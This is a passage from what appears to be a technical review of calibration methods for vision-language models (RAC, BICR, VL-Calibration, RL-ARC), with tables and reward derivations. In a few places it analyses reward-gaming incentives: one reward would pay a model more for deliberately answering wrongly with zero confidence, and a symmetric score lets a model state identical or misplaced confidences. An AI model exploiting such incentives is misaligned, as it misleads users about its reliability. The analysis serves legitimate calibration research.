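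RAC is supposed to make confidence fall as the image gets worse, but for the combined result Cui and colleagues report neither mean confidence at each severity nor AUROC, which would test their aims most directly. Adding ECE to accuracy gives a rough estimate of mean confidence. For the 7B model trained with RAC, the sum is 91% on clean images and 92% on both mildly and severely damaged ones. With GRPO it is 95% on clean images and 96% on damaged ones. On this estimate, RAC made the model about four points less confident everywhere, and its confidence did not visibly fall with damage. ECE also improved slightly more on clean images (from 0.323 to 0.270) than on severely damaged ones (from 0.340 to 0.294). For the other two models, RAC raised the sum, so their ECE seems to have fallen only because accuracy rose faster than confidence.

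The estimate assumes that the model is overconfident at every confidence level. If the model were underconfident on some answers, its mean confidence would be lower than the sum. The estimate could therefore miss some response to damage, but probably not a large one.

### Why heavier corruption backfired

In a separate experiment, Cui and colleagues trained five versions of the 7B model, each with copies corrupted at one fixed severity. The versions trained at 0.2 and 0.4 were better calibrated at every test severity, including the heavy ones, than those trained at 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, which were also less accurate. Cui and colleagues suggest that heavy corruption destabilises training and makes the model systematically underconfident.

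The accuracy figures suggest a more specific cause. With plain GRPO, the 7B model was right on 63.0% of questions with clean images and 61.8% with severely damaged ones. Either the damage left the important details readable or the model could answer many questions without them. A calibrated model should then lower its confidence by about one percentage point. The corruption loss instead requires a fixed minimum gap in confidence plus an amount that grows with severity, whether or not the damage affected the answer. The required gap probably strays further from the true drop in accuracy as the training damage gets heavier.

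Raising the weight on the loss from 0.3 to 0.4 had a similar effect, cutting accuracy to 58.9% and increasing ECE. Cui and colleagues appear to have chosen 0.3 using the same benchmarks they report their main results on, which makes those results look somewhat better than they would on new benchmarks.

### Differences do not fix the level

Even after RAC, the 7B model's ECE was 0.284 and its Brier score 0.300, worse than the 0.25 for stating 50% throughout.

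This is expected, because both losses depend only on differences between confidences, so adding ten points to every confidence changes neither. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and states 95% confidence when it is right and 90% when it is wrong. Its ranking loss is zero and its AUROC is 1, but its ECE is 0.56. The ranking loss would also be zero if the model stated 45% and 40%.

Cui and colleagues chose relative comparisons because, they argue, a right-or-wrong mark is not itself a good probability target, especially for borderline answers. That is true of a single mark, but RLCR's Brier reward uses the same marks and still favours the true probability on average. Cui and colleagues did not try the obvious experiment of adding RAC's comparisons to such a reward, or even compare the two.

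### BICR: a black image and an anchored score

Another method, Blind-Image Contrastive Ranking (BICR), does combine the two. In *Grounded or Guessing?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) leave the VLM unchanged and train a probe on its internal activations to predict whether its answer will be right. They want to catch answers that the model bases on the question's wording instead of the image.

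Ranking-Aware Calibration runs the VLM twice on each training question, once with the real image and once with a black rectangle of the same size. It records the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything. The probe uses these to give a confidence for each run, and a ranking loss penalises the probe unless its confidence is higher with the real image by at least a set margin. With a margin of 0.10, confidences of 70% for the real image and 65% for the black rectangle give a loss of 0.05.

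Unlike RAC's corruption loss, this one applies only to questions the model answered correctly. Khanmohammadi and colleagues reason that when the answer is wrong, there is no reason to require more confidence with the image than without it. They also add two losses, cross-entropy (a form of the log score) and the Brier score, that compare the model's confidence on the real image with whether its answer was correct. These set the overall level of confidence, which a ranking loss does not determine.

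They trained the probe on 20,000 questions about everyday photographs and tested it on about 30,500 other questions, including college-level problems and questions about medical images and financial charts. The figures are averages over five VLMs with up to 27 billion active parameters.

| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The VLM, asked how certain it is | 0.275 | 0.656 |
| Similar probe, cross-entropy only | 0.093 | 0.766 |
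| BICR without the ranking loss | 0.081 | 0.753 |
| BICR without the Brier score | 0.085 | 0.780 |
| BICR | 0.071 | 0.786 |

Most of the improvement over the VLM's self-reported confidence comes from training a probe on correctness labels. Adding the black image raises AUROC by two to three points, depending on the baseline, and slightly improves calibration. BICR ranked answers best on all five models, but on Qwen3-VL-8B the simpler probe had a lower ECE (0.075 against BICR's 0.089). BICR's ECE can't be compared directly with RAC's because the models and questions differ.

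BICR has drawbacks that RAC avoids. Like CoCal, it needs access to the model's activations and doesn't improve the model's stated confidence. Its probe runs before the model answers, so it gives every answer to a question the same score. It could flag the clock question as risky but couldn't score the rollout that answers 12:40 above the one that answers 10:50, which RAC's ranking loss trains the model to do.

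### A controlled test that ends in one number

Comparing a clean image with a damaged copy has an advantage over the binary correctness label because the question, the required facts and the reasoning stay the same, so a change in confidence must come from the visual evidence. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) uses image masking to build a pseudo-label for visual confidence, and other researchers perturb images to diagnose errors.

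RAC uses the comparison only during training. Afterwards, the user submits one image, gets one confidence score, and still can't tell from it whether to take a better photograph or look up the time zones.

The comparison also covers only some perception errors. It trains the model to be less confident when an image is damaged than when it is clean. If the model mixes up the hands of a clock in a sharp photograph, the corruption loss still trains it to be more confident with that photograph than with a blurred copy.

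## Asking for two scores but training on one label

A VLM could state one confidence for what it saw and another for how it reasoned. If it gave 30% for vision and 90% for reasoning on the clock question, the user would know to take a better photograph. But the checker marks only the final answer, and a model trained on that mark alone gets no extra reward for assigning the lower confidence to the step more likely to be wrong.

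### The two-score format

In *VL-Calibration*, the model describes the image in one block of text, reasons from the description in another, and gives its answer. It then analyses how sure it is of each part and rates its visual confidence and reasoning confidence in whole numbers from 0 to 10. In one sample reply, the model works out an angle of 27° from a geometry diagram and gives 8 for vision and 10 for reasoning. The format has no score for knowledge, so doubt about a fact such as the time difference between Tokyo and Delhi would presumably lower the reasoning score.

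The label needs a single number to compare with. The method divides both scores by 10 and takes their harmonic mean, where $v$ is the visual confidence and $r$ the reasoning confidence:

$$\Phi = \frac{2vr}{v + r}$$

For the geometry reply, the harmonic mean is 0.89. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower score than an ordinary average does. If a model has almost no confidence in its reading of the image but full confidence in its reasoning, the average is about 0.5 and the harmonic mean is close to 0. The combined value replaces the single confidence in RLCR's reward. The full method also gives the visual score its own training target, but the format can be trained without one.

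### Why the label cannot separate the scores

This argument uses only the formula above and is not from *VL-Calibration*. The formula treats the two scores alike, so a visual confidence of 0.9 and a reasoning confidence of 0.5 combine to 0.64, and swapping them gives the same result. With RLCR's reward, either pair earns 0.87 for a right answer and −0.41 for a wrong one. If the model mixes up the hands of the clock but subtracts correctly, it earns the same reward whether it gives the lower confidence to its reading or to its subtraction.

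Many other pairs are interchangeable too. Scores of 0.3 and 0.6 combine to 0.4, as do 0.4 and 0.4. A model can therefore write the same number twice. The reward is then the same as RLCR's, and the second score adds no information.

The model can even gain more reward by lowering the score for the step it got right. Suppose it misreads the clock, subtracts correctly, and states 0.9 for vision and 0.5 for reasoning. Lowering the visual score to 0.8 would improve its reward by 0.03, but lowering the reasoning score to 0.4 would improve it by 0.11, because the harmonic mean depends more on the lower score.

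The two scores may still be meaningful. A VLM's training data includes plenty of text about blurry pictures and difficult sums, so the model may already have some ability to distinguish visual difficulty from reasoning difficulty. But the reward doesn't train it to keep or improve that ability.

Researchers have proved a similar result for systems in which a neural network recognises things in an image and fixed logical rules turn them into a decision. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives the example of a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes every pedestrian for a red light, and every red light for a pedestrian, still makes the right decision every time. Whenever the rules give the same label for several readings of an image, training on labels alone can't guarantee the correct reading, even with unlimited data. The theorem is about recognised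 objects, not stated confidence, but the harmonic mean also turns many different inputs into the same output.

### Honest scores look overconfident

A second problem, which the paper also doesn't raise, is that the reward can penalize accurate scores. Suppose the model reads the clock correctly 90% of the time and, when it has, reasons correctly 50% of the time. If the answer is right only when both steps succeed, it is right 45% of the time. The harmonic mean of the two accurate scores is 64%, so the reward treats the model as 19 points overconfident. The model would earn a higher reward by stating 90% and 30%, which have a harmonic mean of 45%, even though 30% understates how often it reasons correctly.

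The problem remains even if success at the two steps is correlated. Two steps can't both succeed more often than the less reliable one does, so the chance that both succeed is at most 50% here. The harmonic mean of two different scores is above the lower one unless that score is zero, so it is conservative only compared with other averages.

*VL-Calibration* tested four ways of combining the scores on Qwen3-VL-4B, but did not test multiplying them. Each test used the full method, including the separate visual target.

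| Rule | 0.9 and 0.5 combine to | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.70 | 72.5% | 0.741 | 0.145 |
| Geometric mean | 0.67 | 72.4% | 0.752 | 0.107 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.64 | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 71.8% | 0.749 | 0.121 |
| Product | 0.45 | – | – | – |

The harmonic mean gave the best results, but that doesn't make it the right way to combine honest scores, because the model learns to state its scores under whichever rule the training uses and can shift them until the combination fits the label. The minimum is closer to the true chance of success, but, as the paper points out, changing the higher score has no effect on the reward, so the model learns nothing about that score. The product would avoid this problem and would suit honest scores, but it wouldn't separate the two sources, since 0.9 × 0.5 equals 0.5 × 0.9.

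Lucky guesses also make the mark harder to interpret. If the clock question has four options and a faulty reply still picks the right one a quarter of the time, accuracy rises from 45% to 59%, which is nearer the harmonic mean. But 23% of the right answers would then come from replies with at least one faulty step, so a mark of 1 would no longer confirm that either step was sound. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which compared ways of supervising mathematical reasoning, named such false positives as the main weakness of checking only final answers.

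### What could break the tie

One option is to use known relationships between questions. A success rate of 45% on the clock question fits 90% for vision and 50% for reasoning, but also the reverse, or about 67% for each. Suppose the model also gets a version that gives Tokyo time in words, and answers it correctly half the time. If it reasons equally well from words and from its own reading of the clock, then reasoning succeeds 50% of the time and vision 90%. Some benchmarks already have this structure. MathVerse presents each problem in six versions that move information from the text to the diagram, and We-Math breaks composite problems into smaller ones.

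Adding such questions to the training set would not be enough, because the model could still give any pair of scores that combine to the right value for each question. The training would have to turn the estimated rates into separate targets for the two scores, or require the same visual score for every question that depends on the same reading.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* gives an example of why such a constraint matters. A network learns to read handwritten digits from labels that give only their sums. If the training set contains 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, the network can satisfy both by reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 rules this out. The first new sum determines how the network must read 5, which determines 4 and 3, and 3 then determines 2. This works because the network has to read a given digit the same way in every sum, but no similar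 constraint links the visual scores for different questions.

The more direct option is to label the intermediate steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, models trained on step labels picked out correct solutions better than models trained on final answers, whatever the amount of training data. For a VLM, someone would have to judge whether each image description is correct, which is expensive. Using another AI model as the judge adds its own errors.

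*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) seems at first to contradict all this. It proves that learning from the total reward for a sequence of steps is not fundamentally harder than learning from a reward for each step. If the data cover the relevant situations and actions well enough, learning from totals increases the amount of data needed by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps. The method finds step rewards that add up to the observed totals.

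But the guarantee covers only the predicted total, so the estimates for individual steps can still be wrong. For example, adding 0.1 to the estimated reward for every first step and subtracting 0.1 from every second step leaves all the totals unchanged. Final labels can therefore be enough to train a model to answer better, but not enough to show where it goes wrong. The proof also assumes that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards, whereas the clock answer requires both steps to succeed.

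### What happened when only the format changed

*VL-Calibration* directly compares versions of Qwen3-VL-4B. One was trained with RLCR. Another stated two scores, but its reward still depended only on their combination and the final answer. The figures are averages over thirteen benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, one score | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Two scores, no new supervision | 70.1% | 0.682 | 0.164 |

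Splitting the score made almost no difference. AUROC fell by 0.012, which may be noise, since the RLCR model's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.010 across five tests with different random seeds. Those tests reused one trained model, and AUROC would probably vary more across separate training runs. Adding a target for the visual score, by contrast, reduced ECE to 0.121.

However, the test measures only the combined score. A model that wrote the same number twice could have the same ECE as one that located every error correctly. A model can also reach a low ECE without checking its work. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* that it can learn how often it tends to be right at each level of difficulty. The ablation is good evidence that the format alone doesn't improve overall calibration, but it doesn't show whether the two separate scores meant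 anything. The argument that they didn't rests mainly on the symmetry of the reward.

### RL-ARC: confidence in the reasoning and in the answer

A text-only method seems to have had more success with two scores. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ask a language model for its confidence that its reasoning is sound and, separately, that its answer is right. The answer confidence $a$ gets RLCR's reward. The reasoning confidence $r$ enters through a penalty that depends on whether the answer was right:

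$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} 0.4\,(a - r)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0.15\,r^2 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

No one checks the reasoning during training. Training pushes the reasoning score toward the answer score when the answer is right and toward zero when it is wrong. So if the model reasons badly but guesses the right answer, training still raises the reasoning score whenever it is below the answer score.

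Setting the derivatives of the expected reward to zero gives the best pair of scores for any chance $p$ of a right answer, though Lee and Lee do not derive this pair.

| Chance that the answer is right | Best answer confidence | Best reasoning confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28% | 15% |
| 50% | 47% | 34% |
| 70% | 67% | 58% |
| 90% | 89% | 85% |

The penalty pulls the answer score slightly below the true probability. More importantly, both scores depend only on $p$, so the reasoning score adds no information to the answer score. A fully trained model would state 85% for its reasoning whenever its answer had a 90% chance of being right, even if it had good evidence that the reasoning was flawed.

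The method still improved on RLCR. Lee and Lee trained three models on mathematics and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems and six sets of complex reasoning and factual questions. Each cell gives the average for RLCR, then for RL-ARC.

| Model | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, other | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.8% → 56.5% | 0.22 → 0.18 | 46.0% → 47.3% | 0.20 → 0.16 | 0.54 → 0.54 |
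| Qwen3-8B | 66.0% → 66.1% | 0.16 → 0.15 | 51.0% → 51.6% | 0.22 → 0.17 | 0.66 → 0.69 |
| Llama-8B | 52.1% → 56.7% | 0.29 → 0.25 | 42.1% → 43.3% | 0.28 → 0.19 | 0.64 → 0.64 |

Ranking improved clearly only on Qwen3-8B, whose AUROC on mathematics also rose from 0.76 to 0.83. Three of the six mathematics sets contain 30 or 40 problems, so the mathematics averages are noisy.

Lee and Lee also tested the two parts of the penalty separately on Qwen2.5-7B. On the non-mathematical sets, using only the part for wrong answers gave an ECE of 0.15, slightly better than the full method, while using only the part for right answers gave 0.21, no better than RLCR. The first result is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning confidence guides answer confidence. With only the penalty for wrong answers, nothing rewards a high reasoning score, so the best policy is to state zero for reasoning every time.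 The reward for the answer score is then exactly the same as in RLCR.

A more likely explanation is that learning to write lower numbers for reasoning also makes the model write lower numbers for its answers, which helps an overconfident model. Lee and Lee ran a test that gives this some support. They randomly reassigned the stated confidences among the answers, which removes any link between a confidence and its answer. On mathematics, ECE rose only from 0.18 to 0.19, still below RLCR's 0.22, so most of the gain over RLCR came from the overall distribution of the confidences. On the other sets, ECE rose from 0.16 to 0.19, close to RLCR's 0.20, so the match between confidence and answer mattered more there.

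RL-ARC's gains don't contradict the ablation on Qwen3-VL-4B, because RL-ARC changes the reward as well as the format. The closest comparison is with two variants that combined the reasoning and answer scores into an arithmetic or geometric mean. Their ECE was 0.24 and 0.25 on mathematics and 0.25 and 0.23 elsewhere, worse than RLCR in every case. Lee and Lee also list a version with both penalties set to zero, which should be exactly equivalent to the ablation. But its results are identical to RLCR's in every figure, so it is probably the RLCR run itself rather than a model that stated two scores.

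Lee and Lee did check whether the reasoning score matched the quality of the reasoning. Another language model judged whether each piece of reasoning supported the correct answer, and RL-ARC improved the calibration of the reasoning score against those judgments more than RLCR did. It also produced the largest drop in right answers backed by wrong or irrelevant reasoning. Lee and Lee acknowledge that the judge makes mistakes. Its standard is also close to whether the answer was right, because reasoning that supports the correct answer usually ends in it. A reasoning score that just followed the answer score would therefore do well on this test too. A better test would use only replies where either the answer or the reasoning is sound but not both, such as right answers reached by faulty reasoning, and check whether the reasoning score falls while the answer score stays high.

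## Supervising visual confidence with the model's own signals: VL-Calibration

In its main experiments, *VL-Calibration* (ACL 2026) uses 12,000 questions, eight rollouts per question and 15 passes through the data, which produces 1.44 million image descriptions. Having Gemini 3 Pro mark each description as right or wrong would cost $43,200, at $0.03 per judgment. The method instead computes a substitute label (a pseudo-label) from the model's own word probabilities, which adds about 11% to GRPO's training time.

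### Measuring reliance on the image

The model first describes the image. The training program then hides a random 80% of the image's patches, the small squares into which a VLM divides an image, and runs the same description through the model again. With most of the image hidden, the model assigns different probabilities to the same words.

At position $t$ in the description, let $P_t(w)$ be the probability of token $w$ with the full image and $Q_t(w)$ its probability with the masked one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ. VL-Calibration averages it over the $T$ tokens of the description:

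$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_{w} P_t(w)\,\ln\frac{P_t(w)}{Q_t(w)}$$

If hiding the image changes nothing, $D$ is zero, and the model could have written the same description from the question alone. A large $D$ means the description depended on the image.

An earlier method used the same comparison to improve accuracy. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, examined 200 errors by a GRPO-trained VLM and traced 67% of them to misreading the image. They then trained models to maximise the divergence while still answering correctly. Because the divergence has no upper limit, a model can inflate it without reading the image any more accurately, and training can collapse. They prevented this by also penalising entropy, which VL-Calibration combines with the divergence.

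### Measuring indecision

A model can depend on the image and still hesitate between two readings of it. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_{w} P_t(w)\,\ln P_t(w)$$

It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. The visual certainty score combines the two measures:

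$$S = \ln(D + \epsilon) - \ln(H + \epsilon)$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ avoids taking the logarithm of zero. $S$ is high when the description depends on the image and the model has little uncertainty over which words to use.

Suppose the model is describing the Tokyo clock and assigns probability only to "4" and "2" for the hour. With the image masked, it assigns each a probability of 0.5. The table shows the score for single words, but the method first averages $D$ and $H$ over the whole description.

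| Next word | With the image | With the masked image | $D$ | $H$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hour, read decisively | "4" 90%, "2" 10% | 50%, 50% | 0.37 | 0.33 | +0.1 |
| The hour, read hesitantly | "4" 60%, "2" 40% | 50%, 50% | 0.02 | 0.67 | −3.5 |
| "hand", after "the short" | "hand" 99%, other 1% | 98%, 2% | 0.003 | 0.06 | −2.9 |

The word "hand" scores low although the model is almost certain of it, because it would write that word without seeing the clock.

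Neither formula uses the correct reading, so if the model mixes up the hands and assigns 90% to "2" and 10% to "4", $D$, $H$ and $S$ are the same as in the first row. The score separates certain readings from uncertain ones, so it can serve as a proxy for correctness only to the extent that models are more uncertain when they misread.

A model can misread an image even when its answer depends strongly on that image. *Reading or Guessing?* (2026) found such errors when VLMs transcribed printed editions of Ancient Greek and substituted Latin characters for Greek ones. The divergence would more easily catch errors that depend less on the image. For example, when olmOCR-2-7B, one of the models, replaced a word with a different fluent word, the replacement tended to remain probable without the image.

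Random masking also doesn't target the part of the image that matters. A long description of the wall around the clock could raise $D$ even if the model guessed the time. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) defines a similar measure that uses an object detector to find the region relevant to the question and blurs only that region. This would test whether the model relies on the clock itself, but a decisive misreading would still score well.

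### From a score to a training target

$S$ has no natural scale, so the program compares each description with the others in its training batch. It subtracts the batch average from $S$, divides by the batch standard deviation, and passes the result $z$ through a sigmoid, a curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

An average description gets a target of 0.50. One standard deviation above average gives 0.73, and one below gives 0.27.

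Each target ranks a description relative to the others in its batch, so descriptions with a target of 0.8 aren't necessarily correct 80% of the time. The targets average about 0.5 whether the model reads 90% or 50% of a batch's images correctly. The same description could get 0.73 in a batch of difficult images and 0.27 in a batch of easy ones.

The full reward adds a penalty for missing this target. With $c$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $v$ the visual confidence and $\Phi$ the harmonic mean of the two stated scores, it is

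$$R = c - 2(\Phi - c)^2 - 0.4(v - s)^2$$

The first two terms are RLCR's reward with the Brier score doubled. Tan and colleagues showed that, with this weighting, a model with less than a 50% chance of being right earns more on average by deliberately answering wrongly and stating zero confidence. The visual term doesn't remove this incentive, because the harmonic mean is zero if either score is zero, so the model could match its visual target and state zero for reasoning. There is no sign that the trained models did this. On the difficult competition problems of MathVision, the 4B model was right 48.3% of the time, compared with 44.0% for the best baseline.

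### Reasoning confidence as a remainder

The reward contains no separate term for reasoning confidence $r$. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the model does best when $v = s$ and $\Phi = p$, provided that both are possible. These two conditions determine the reasoning score:

$$r = \frac{pv}{2v - p}$$

For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the best reasoning confidence depends on the visual target as follows.

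| Visual confidence | Best reasoning confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 75% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 48% |
| 90% | 45% |

The reasoning could be identical in all four cases. The reasoning score falls only because the visual score rises while the chance of a right answer stays the same.

Errors in the pseudo-label therefore pass into the reasoning score. Suppose the model decisively misreads the clock, so its visual target is 80%. If it has learned that its answers to such questions are right only 30% of the time, the best reasoning confidence is 18%. A user who trusted the two scores would check the subtraction, which was correct, instead of taking another photograph. The reasoning score would also fall if the model were unsure of the time difference.

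Sometimes the model cannot satisfy both conditions. With a visual confidence of 50%, the combined score cannot exceed 67%, even if reasoning confidence is 100%. For an average description and an answer that is 90% likely to be right, the best compromise is 100% for reasoning and about 72% for vision, which combine to 84%. Visual confidence ends up well away from its target because the penalty on the combined score has five times the weight of the penalty on visual confidence. It therefore partly reflects whether the answer is likely to be right.

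### Heavier penalties for uncertain words

VL-Calibration also uses the certainty score to adjust GRPO's updates. It computes $S$ for each token of the description, standardises the values within that reply, and maps them to between 0 and 1. If the reply has a negative advantage, each token in the description gets the advantage

$$A_t = A\,\big(1 + 0.1\,(1 - 2s_t)\big)$$

The wrong rollout in the earlier group of four had an advantage of −1.73. A description token with a certainty of 0.1 would get −1.87, and one with a certainty of 0.9 would get −1.59. Reasoning tokens keep the original advantage, and so do all tokens in replies with a positive advantage.

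The rule is meant to discourage ungrounded guesses while protecting valid perception, but it doesn't account for why the reply failed. If the model reads the clock correctly and then subtracts wrongly, the rule still penalizes the words of the correct description, especially the less certain ones. If the model confidently misreads the clock, the rule penalizes the wrong hour less than the less certain words around it.

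Some of the uncertainty also comes from wording. Among the least certain tokens in sample descriptions, the researchers found content words such as "highest" and "negative", but also connecting words such as "while" and "indicating". A connecting word usually has several acceptable alternatives and depends little on the image, so it has high entropy and low divergence even when the model has perceived the image correctly.

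### Results on thirteen benchmarks

The training questions came from ViRL39K, a varied collection of visual reasoning problems. The tests covered geometry, competition mathematics, logic, counting, science and everyday knowledge. The researchers also trained the same VLMs with existing calibration methods, of which RLCR was the strongest.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
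| Qwen3-VL-4B | None | 51.6% | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Best baseline | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 61.0% | 0.553 | 0.401 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Best baseline | 73.1% | 0.670 | 0.171 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | VL-Calibration | 76.1% | 0.764 | 0.071 |

Accuracy was 2.3 points higher than the best baseline's on the smaller model and 3.0 points higher on the larger one. ECE was lower on all thirteen benchmarks for both models. Ranking, measured by AUROC, also improved on almost every benchmark and was slightly worse only on two mathematics benchmarks for the 4B model.

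The figures for the untrained models are less reliable. On Geo3K, a set of geometry problems, the untrained 4B model has an accuracy of 51.4%, an AUROC of 0.504 and an ECE of 0.773. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, as an AUROC near 0.5 suggests, accuracy is near 51% at every confidence level, and the gap between confidence and accuracy can't be much larger than 0.51. The three figures therefore can't all describe the same replies. The untrained model probably often failed to write a readable confidence, and those replies counted towards accuracy but not calibration. Consistent with this, a plot from a later test on a single benchmark has 3,087 confidence scores for the untrained model and 3,653 for the trained one. The comparison with RLCR is therefore a better guide to what the method adds.

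If the visual target helps the model recognise visual errors, the benefit should be greatest where seeing is the main difficulty. Results on a counting benchmark fit this expectation, with AUROC rising from 0.577 to 0.797 on the 4B model and from 0.495 to 0.723 on the 8B model, the largest gains over the best baseline for both. But the models got only 6% to 7% of these questions wrong, so the figures are noisy. Results on MathVerse do not fit, because AUROC improved no more on the problems that require the diagram than on the full benchmark.

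The 4B model's ECE improved least on MMMU-Pro, which covers college-level subjects, falling only from 0.340 to 0.335. Missing knowledge could explain this, since the method has no score for it. But the cause is uncertain, because the 8B model's ECE fell from 0.357 to 0.220 on the same questions, and the 4B model's ECE reached 0.017 on A-OKVQA, which also requires outside knowledge.

The method also worked on InternVL3.5-4B, a model from a different developer. ECE was 0.103, compared with 0.209 for RLCR, and accuracy was 3.3 points higher. A larger, 30-billion-parameter Qwen model reached an ECE of 0.082. The researchers compared that model only with P(True) on the untrained version, so the result doesn't show how much the visual target contributed at that size.

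### Which parts made the difference

Stating two scores without a visual target gave no improvement over RLCR. The researchers then added the other parts to the 4B model's training.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two scores, no visual target | 70.1% | 0.682 | 0.164 |
| Target from entropy only | 68.8% | 0.723 | 0.119 |
| Target from divergence only | 70.9% | 0.721 | 0.124 |
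| Target from both | 71.5% | 0.751 | 0.121 |
| Target from both, with token penalties | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |

Either signal alone produces most of the drop in ECE, but combining them improves ranking and makes training more stable. Using only entropy made the model's entropy collapse, so its text became almost deterministic, while using only divergence made entropy grow uncontrollably.

The reward helps to explain this instability. A right answer gets a higher reward when the combined score is high, and the model can state a high visual confidence without a penalty only if the visual target is high too. Training therefore favours right answers whose descriptions have high targets. This effect is indirect, since a visual confidence of 10% with a target of 10% has no penalty. If the target depends only on entropy, the model can raise it by writing more predictable text.

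The token penalties change each token's advantage by at most 10%, yet they lowered ECE by 0.023 and raised accuracy by 1.2 points. Across five evaluations of the final model, the standard deviation was about 0.8 points for accuracy and 0.005 for ECE, though separate training runs would probably vary more.

Part of the improvement in ECE might also be unrelated to vision. The targets average about 0.5, and almost any targets with that average would lower an overconfident model's confidence. Shuffling the pseudo-labels among the replies would be a simple test of this, because it would keep their average but remove their connection with the image. The researchers did not run this test, but their comparison of ways to damage the image provides similar evidence.

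| Damage used to compute the divergence | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of patches masked | 65.0% | 0.688 | 0.188 |
| 50% masked | 68.2% | 0.711 | 0.151 |
| 80% masked | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |
| 100% masked | 69.1% | 0.722 | 0.142 |
| Whole image blurred | 70.8% | 0.758 | 0.105 |
| Everything but the centre removed | 69.9% | 0.706 | 0.148 |

The targets average about 0.5 in every row, but the results differ widely, so the content of the pseudo-label evidently matters. A poor pseudo-label can also do harm, since masking only 20% of the patches gave worse accuracy and ECE than RLCR, which has no visual target.

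### Does visual confidence track visual errors?

The researchers first checked the pseudo-label. The untrained 4B model wrote 1,500 detailed image captions, and Gemini 3 Pro judged whether each was correct. The certainty score distinguished correct captions from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.746. It beat every alternative they tried, including agreement among repeated samples, but only when masking covered more than about 65% of the image. The pseudo-label is therefore informative but often wrong, and Gemini's judgments also contain errors. Training also changes how the model writes, and the researchers did not repeat the check on the trained model's captions.

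They then tested the model's stated visual confidence by sampling 1,000 problems and marking by hand whether the model had read the image correctly in each reply.

| Model | Mean visual confidence, image read correctly | Mean visual confidence, image misread |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 91% | 74% |
| VL-Calibration | 79% | 36% |

The gap grew from 17 points to 43. Because people judged the descriptions directly, this is the best evidence that the visual score reflects whether the model described the image correctly. The results also suggest that the reward for the combined score affects the visual score. If about three quarters of the descriptions were correct, roughly in line with the model's accuracy, then its visual confidence averaged 68%, well above the average target of about 50%.

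However, the comparison does not show that visual confidence can locate an error. When the model misreads the image, its answer is usually wrong, and the training lowers the combined score when an answer is likely to be wrong. Much of the gap could therefore come from general doubt about the answer. A stricter test would use only wrong answers and compare visual confidence between those where the model misread the image and those where it read the image correctly but reasoned badly.

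The researchers' failure analysis comes closer to this. From another 1,000 hand-checked replies, they selected wrong answers with a combined confidence above 40% and right answers with a combined confidence below 50%, and sorted them by cause.

| Replies | Cause | Visual confidence | Reasoning confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but confident | Misread or invented visual details | 72% | 58% |
| Wrong but confident | Faulty reasoning | 54% | 67% |
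| Wrong but confident | Relied on expectations, not the image | 39% | 64% |
| Right but doubtful | Ambiguous visual details | 34% | 74% |
| Right but doubtful | Problem too hard to reason through | 39% | 21% |
| Right but doubtful | Too much visual detail | 40% | 35% |

Among the right answers, the scores match the causes well. Among the confident wrong answers, the lower score is for the wrong step in both main cases. The model stated less confidence in its reasoning when it had misread the image, and less in its vision when it had reasoned badly. Misreading was the most common cause in this group. The scores did identify replies that relied on expectations instead of the image, which is the failure the divergence measures most directly.

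This selection is not representative of all errors, because the researchers required a fairly high combined score. That excluded misreadings for which a low visual score had already lowered the combined score. But users are least likely to check confident errors, and for these the two scores would often suggest the wrong fix.

The researchers also cite the spread of the visual and reasoning confidence scores as evidence that they measure different things. When visual confidence was between 80% and 90%, reasoning confidence ranged from 10% to 100%. When reasoning confidence was at least 90%, visual confidence ranged from 30% to 100%. These ranges show that the model doesn't just give the same number for both. But training visual confidence to match any target the model can predict would separate the scores in this way, as long as the target differed from the chance of a right answer, whether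 or not it measured perception.

In a last test, they removed the images from DynaMath, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, and left the text unchanged.

| Model | Mean confidence with images | Mean confidence without images |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93% | 70% |
| RLCR | 94% | 53% |
| VL-Calibration | 83% | 22% |

VL-Calibration's confidence responded most strongly. With images, it was also closer to the model's accuracy of 75%. The test shows that the model can detect when there is nothing to see. Detecting that it has misread a visible clock is harder, and the pseudo-label helps less with that. Yang and colleagues later found that the model's scores respond only weakly to the content of its own description and reasoning.

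### PDCR: rewarding visual steps through the right answer

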